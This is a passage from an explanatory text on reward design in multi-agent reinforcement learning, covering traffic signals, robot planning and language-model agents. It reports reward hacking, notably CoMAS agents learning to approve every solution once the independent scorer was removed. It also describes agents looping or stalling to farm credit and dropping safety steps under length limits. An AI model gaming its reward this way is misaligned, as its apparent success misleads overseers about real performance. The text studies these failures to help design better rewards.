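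The researchers scored every agent by the time cars spent stopped, but in heavy traffic the agent rewarded for reducing stopped time did much worse than the one rewarded for short queues. They suggest this is because stopped time carries over information from earlier steps, whereas queues and speeds describe the present moment. The agent rewarded for the number of cars that cleared the junction did worst of all. Apart from the effect of discounting, its reward was the same for a car that had waited 100 seconds as for one that had waited 10.

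For networks of junctions, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues point to good results with "pressure", which compares the traffic before a junction with the traffic beyond it. Pressure is still a single measure, but it discourages sending cars into a road that is already full.

### Why the traffic rewards could leave out safety

None of these simple rewards includes a penalty for crashes. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that signals make a junction safe by giving conflicting movements green lights at different times. A yellow light and then a short all-red period separate these greens, and the agent can't skip either. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left out reward terms for accidents and frequent switching because the signal controller already handles both.

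The safety rule is thus a hard constraint on every action rather than a term in the reward. If the agent could turn all the lights green at once, a reward for short queues might favour doing so, at least in a simulator where cars can drive through each other. The traffic results therefore don't show that a designer can drop a collision penalty when nothing else prevents collisions.

A simple reward may also omit a rule that nobody thought to state. Suppose a car waits alone in a side street and adds 1 to the queue in every step. With a discount factor of 0.8, which the Manchester agents used, the total discounted penalty for leaving it there forever is $1/(1-0.8)=5$ points. If letting it out would stop six cars on the main road for even one step, the agent earns more reward by leaving it waiting.

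An average can hide one driver's long wait. In half an hour of light traffic, about 860 cars pass through the Manchester junction, so a five-minute wait for one of them raises the average wait by only 0.35 seconds. If no driver should wait more than two minutes, the designer has to state that rule and record the longest wait.

### When agents approve everything

Removing the wrong part of a reward can give agents an easy way to collect the maximum. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained agents built on language models to answer questions in mathematics, coding and science without an answer key. One step proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a third gives the solution a score $s$ from 1 (wrong) to 3 (correct) in the light of the criticism. For each step, the system picks one of the agents at random. The rewards are

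$$r_{\text{solution}}=\frac{s-1}{2},\qquad r_{\text{criticism}}=\frac{3-s}{2}.$$

The two always add up to 1, so a critic earns a reward only if the scorer accepts that the solution has faults. The scorer earns nothing for a high or low score, and loses a point only if the system can't read its answer.

In one experiment, Xue and colleagues removed the scoring step. A solution's reward then depended directly on how many critics supported it, and critics earned a reward for agreeing with each other. The agents learned to support every solution, which gave solvers and critics the maximum reward. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards 1.0, but the agents did worse on standard tests than the model had before training.

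This experiment removed the scorer and also replaced part of the reward. Keeping the original opposition between solver and critic wouldn't have helped, because a critic whose own verdict sets both rewards gets the most reward by rejecting every solution. Rewarding critics for agreement instead leads them to approve every solution. The scorer prevents both outcomes because it isn't rewarded for either verdict.

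A second experiment kept the scorer but removed the criticism. Average reward again started at about 0.8, but this time fell as the agents became stricter judges. They also ended up below the untrained model.

The reward curves alone would have been misleading. In the full system, the solver's and critic's rewards add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 whatever the agents learn, apart from penalties for unreadable scores. This formula explains the steady curve around 0.5, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of stable training. Tests outside training showed that the full system improved the agents and both reduced versions made them worse.

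### A limit on the number of steps

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *VIKI-R*, trained one model to plan for several robots from an image and an instruction. Since a single planner chooses all the actions, the robots don't have to coordinate separate policies. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, a plan $A$ with $N(A)$ actions earns

$$r(A)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A \text{ works and } N(A)\le N_{\text{ref}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

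where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of a reference plan. The researchers call the second condition a step penalty, although it works differently from a deduction of 0.1 points per step. A plan that is one action too long earns nothing, and no gain elsewhere in the plan can make up for it.

They tested the effect of this condition on 1,000 difficult tasks.

| Result | Without the step penalty | With the step penalty |
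|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar types of scene | 8.0% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar scenes | 7.1% | 46.8% |
| Average actions beyond the reference plan | 1.97 | 0.05 |

The accuracy figures overstate how much the step penalty improved the robots' ability to do the job. A plan counts as accurate only if it works and is no longer than the reference plan, so the test favors short plans, just as the penalty does. Without the penalty, plans were on average about two actions too long, and a plan of that length counts as a failure even if it works. The results don't separate plans that would have failed from plans that would have worked but taken too many actions.

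The effect was much smaller in a second comparison. On the full test set, removing the "step reward" reduced accuracy from 95.22 to 92.06 per cent on familiar scenes and from 33.25 to 29.51 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

The two comparisons are hard to reconcile. In the second, the model without the step reward failed only 143 of the 1,800 familiar tasks. If the difficult tasks came from the same set, at most about 155 could be familiar, since the model failed 92 per cent of those, and the other 845 would be unfamiliar. The model with the step penalty would then have solved about 395 of these difficult tasks but only 10 of the 373 remaining easier ones. The comparisons probably used different models, tasks or versions of the term, so the increase from 8 to 96 per cent is a poor guide to what a step penalty usually achieves.

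A limit on plan length can also lead robots to drop a safety precaution. For example, Robot A stops for four steps to look round the bend in the corridor. If the designer bases the limit on a reference plan in which the robot drives straight in, every plan that includes the stop is too long and earns no reward. The reference plan should include every precaution the robots must take.

### Detailed guidance or the outcome alone

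Some reward terms give credit for progress towards a goal that another term already rewards. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed such terms when training pairs of language-model agents. One agent wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the other checked the result and decided on the answer. The puzzles were small Sudokus, routes across a 10×10 grid, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

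In the route puzzle, the detailed reward gives the team credit for getting closer to the goal and the planning agent credit for choosing a step on a shortest path. In Sokoban, it gives the team credit for each box on a marked square and the planning agent credit for not pushing boxes into corners where they get stuck. The outcome-only version drops these terms and rewards the team for solving the puzzle. It still rewards each agent for an answer in a valid format.

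The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. (Two tables in the paper give the untrained results for Sokoban and Sudoku in opposite order. The figures here come from the main results.)

| Puzzle | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| Sudoku | 72.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Route across a grid | 71.0 | 89.0 | 93.0 |

Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the detailed guidance. The remaining differences are small and reported without error ranges. They look larger as failure rates, which rose from 4 to 7 per cent in Sokoban and from 7 to 11 per cent on the routes. In a task where each failure damages something, a designer might still want the detailed reward.

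Dropping the guidance also removes a possible loophole. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal, the detailed route reward pays the team

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d_{t-1}-d_t}{d_0}\right)$$

until it arrives. Moving away loses nothing, so an agent that maximised the sum of these rewards could gain by going back and forth, like the bicycle in the earlier example.

The training method makes this less of a problem. Zhao and colleagues generate four alternative answers from one agent in the same situation and compare their immediate rewards. An answer that moves the agent away from the goal scores worse than one that moves it closer, and the agent gets no credit for the points it could earn by returning. With the same reward, an algorithm that adds up future rewards could teach the agent to loop.

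The outcome-only reward worked here because the agents already solved some puzzles before training. By contrast, Kang and colleagues' two smaller models initially produced an acceptable plan in fewer than 0.5 per cent of familiar tasks. Reinforcement learning alone left them at 0 and 0.17 per cent, because they almost never received the reward for a good plan. When the researchers first trained the models on 500 worked examples, reinforcement learning with the same reward raised their rates to 93.61 and 95.22 per cent. A designer who removes guidance from the reward may therefore have to supply it another way, such as through worked examples.

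### Adding a penalty or a credit

Adding a term can also lower an agent's final performance, as a penalty on the agent's behaviour did in the single-agent study *DeSA*. Such a penalty can still be worth adding if the behaviour itself is harmful, but the designer has to know how much it lowers performance.

Another single-agent study, *RLVP*, used a penalty without a reward for the outcome, and success fell to zero. A penalty alone gives an agent no reason to do the task, because the agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

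In *RLVP*, a credit for fulfilling the rule helped agents learn. An agent learns from a penalty only that it did something wrong, but a credit can show it a right action. For example, if a robot must sound a horn before entering a corridor, it can learn to do so directly from a credit for sounding the horn.

How often the agent can earn the credit affects what it learns. A credit for every step without a violation can give the agent more reward for stalling than for finishing, as in the earlier example with a 50-step limit. If the robot can earn the horn credit repeatedly by entering and leaving the corridor, it may learn to do that instead of making deliveries. The designer can limit the credit to one per delivery and give it only when the load arrives.

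### Is it only dangerous to remove the sole statement of a rule?

These experiments suggest that, as a rule of thumb, a designer can remove reward terms that duplicate the goal or merely guide learning, but should keep any term that alone expresses a rule. Adding waiting time to a reward based on queue length didn't shorten journeys, and the puzzle-solving agents did nearly as well without detailed guidance. By contrast, agents approved everything once no independent scorer judged their solutions, and plans grew longer once nothing required them to be short. In the simulated factory, agents that were rewarded for tasks but not penalized for breaking rules kept breaking them.

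However, removing the reward terms that guide agents can prevent them from learning. The factory agents rewarded only for completed items never learned the task, even though that reward matched the goal. A team that does nothing may be harmless in a warehouse, but it can cause harm if its job is to put out fires.

Duplicate terms aren't always safe to remove either. In *Coordination Matters*, the penalty for choosing the same task barely changed the return, but with it one algorithm had 22 per cent fewer conflicts. If those conflicts had been near-collisions, the penalty would have been worth keeping. Another example is the language-model agents without criticism, whose training failed even though a scorer still judged whether solutions were correct.

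Removing the only reward term that expresses a rule doesn't always do serious harm. Without the step penalty, plans were about two actions longer, which may not matter if nobody is waiting. Agents may also have no reason to break a rule, even if no reward term covers it.

A reward term's role can change when other parts of the system change. A collision penalty duplicates the signal controller's protection as long as the controller separates conflicting traffic. If an engineer installs a controller that lets the agent set each light freely, the penalty becomes the only part of the system that encodes the safety rule. A change in traffic can have the same effect, as it did for the corridor robots.

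The hypothesis is therefore false as a general claim, but it is a sensible guide to which terms need the most caution. The designer should be most reluctant to remove a term when no other term, filter or controller enforces the same rule. For the other terms, the designer still needs an experiment to find out what removing them does.

### A test before removing a term

Suppose B is in the corridor in 5 per cent of episodes when A arrives, and a collision penalty of 10 points is enough to make A stop and look. If the designer removes the penalty, A no longer stops to look, which saves 0.4 points per episode. If collisions don't prevent deliveries, the team completes as many jobs as before in less time, so its task return rises. A designer who compared only task returns would therefore favour removing the penalty, even though the collision rate rises from 0 to 5 per cent.

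A removal test therefore has to measure violations, stalling and completed work separately:

1. Write down which rule or goal the term serves, and list every other term, filter or controller that enforces it.
2. Set the largest acceptable change in each measure before training starts.
3. Train several teams with the term and several without it. Give both groups the same training time, random seeds and exploration. If one group gets newly tuned weights, tune the other group's weights with the same effort.
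4. Test both groups in the same situations, and leave the term out of the task return for both.
5. Repeat the test with more agents, heavier traffic and larger gains from breaking the rule.

The measures need definitions that a team can't satisfy by doing nothing.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Task return | Rewards for the job and for saving time, without the term under test |
| Violations | Number per episode and per attempt, and the severity of the worst ones |
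| Stalling | Episodes that reach the time limit, steps without progress, and the longest wait |
| Completion | Share of jobs finished, including episodes in which the team finishes only some |

If a filter or the simulator blocks violations, the designer should also count the blocked attempts. Otherwise, a team that constantly tries to enter an occupied corridor records no more violations than one that waits. A second test with the filter off, in simulation only, shows how much the team depends on the filter.

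Measuring rare violations takes many test episodes. If a team has no collisions in 300 independent episodes, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that its collision rate is below about 1 per cent. The designer needs about 2,300 episodes for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Running extra episodes with one trained team can't replace training several teams, because separate training runs can produce policies with very different collision rates.

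Together, the results of removing a reward term can suggest what it was doing. If violations rise while task completion stays the same, the term was enforcing a rule, and the designer should keep it or replace it with a budget or a filter. If completion falls and stalling rises, the term was probably helping the agents learn. The designer can then try using it only early in training and test the final team again.

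If removing a term from the reward in a test changes nothing by more than the agreed amount, the designer can leave it out. The designer should still count violations of the term's rule, because the test covers only the traffic, team sizes and algorithm tried.
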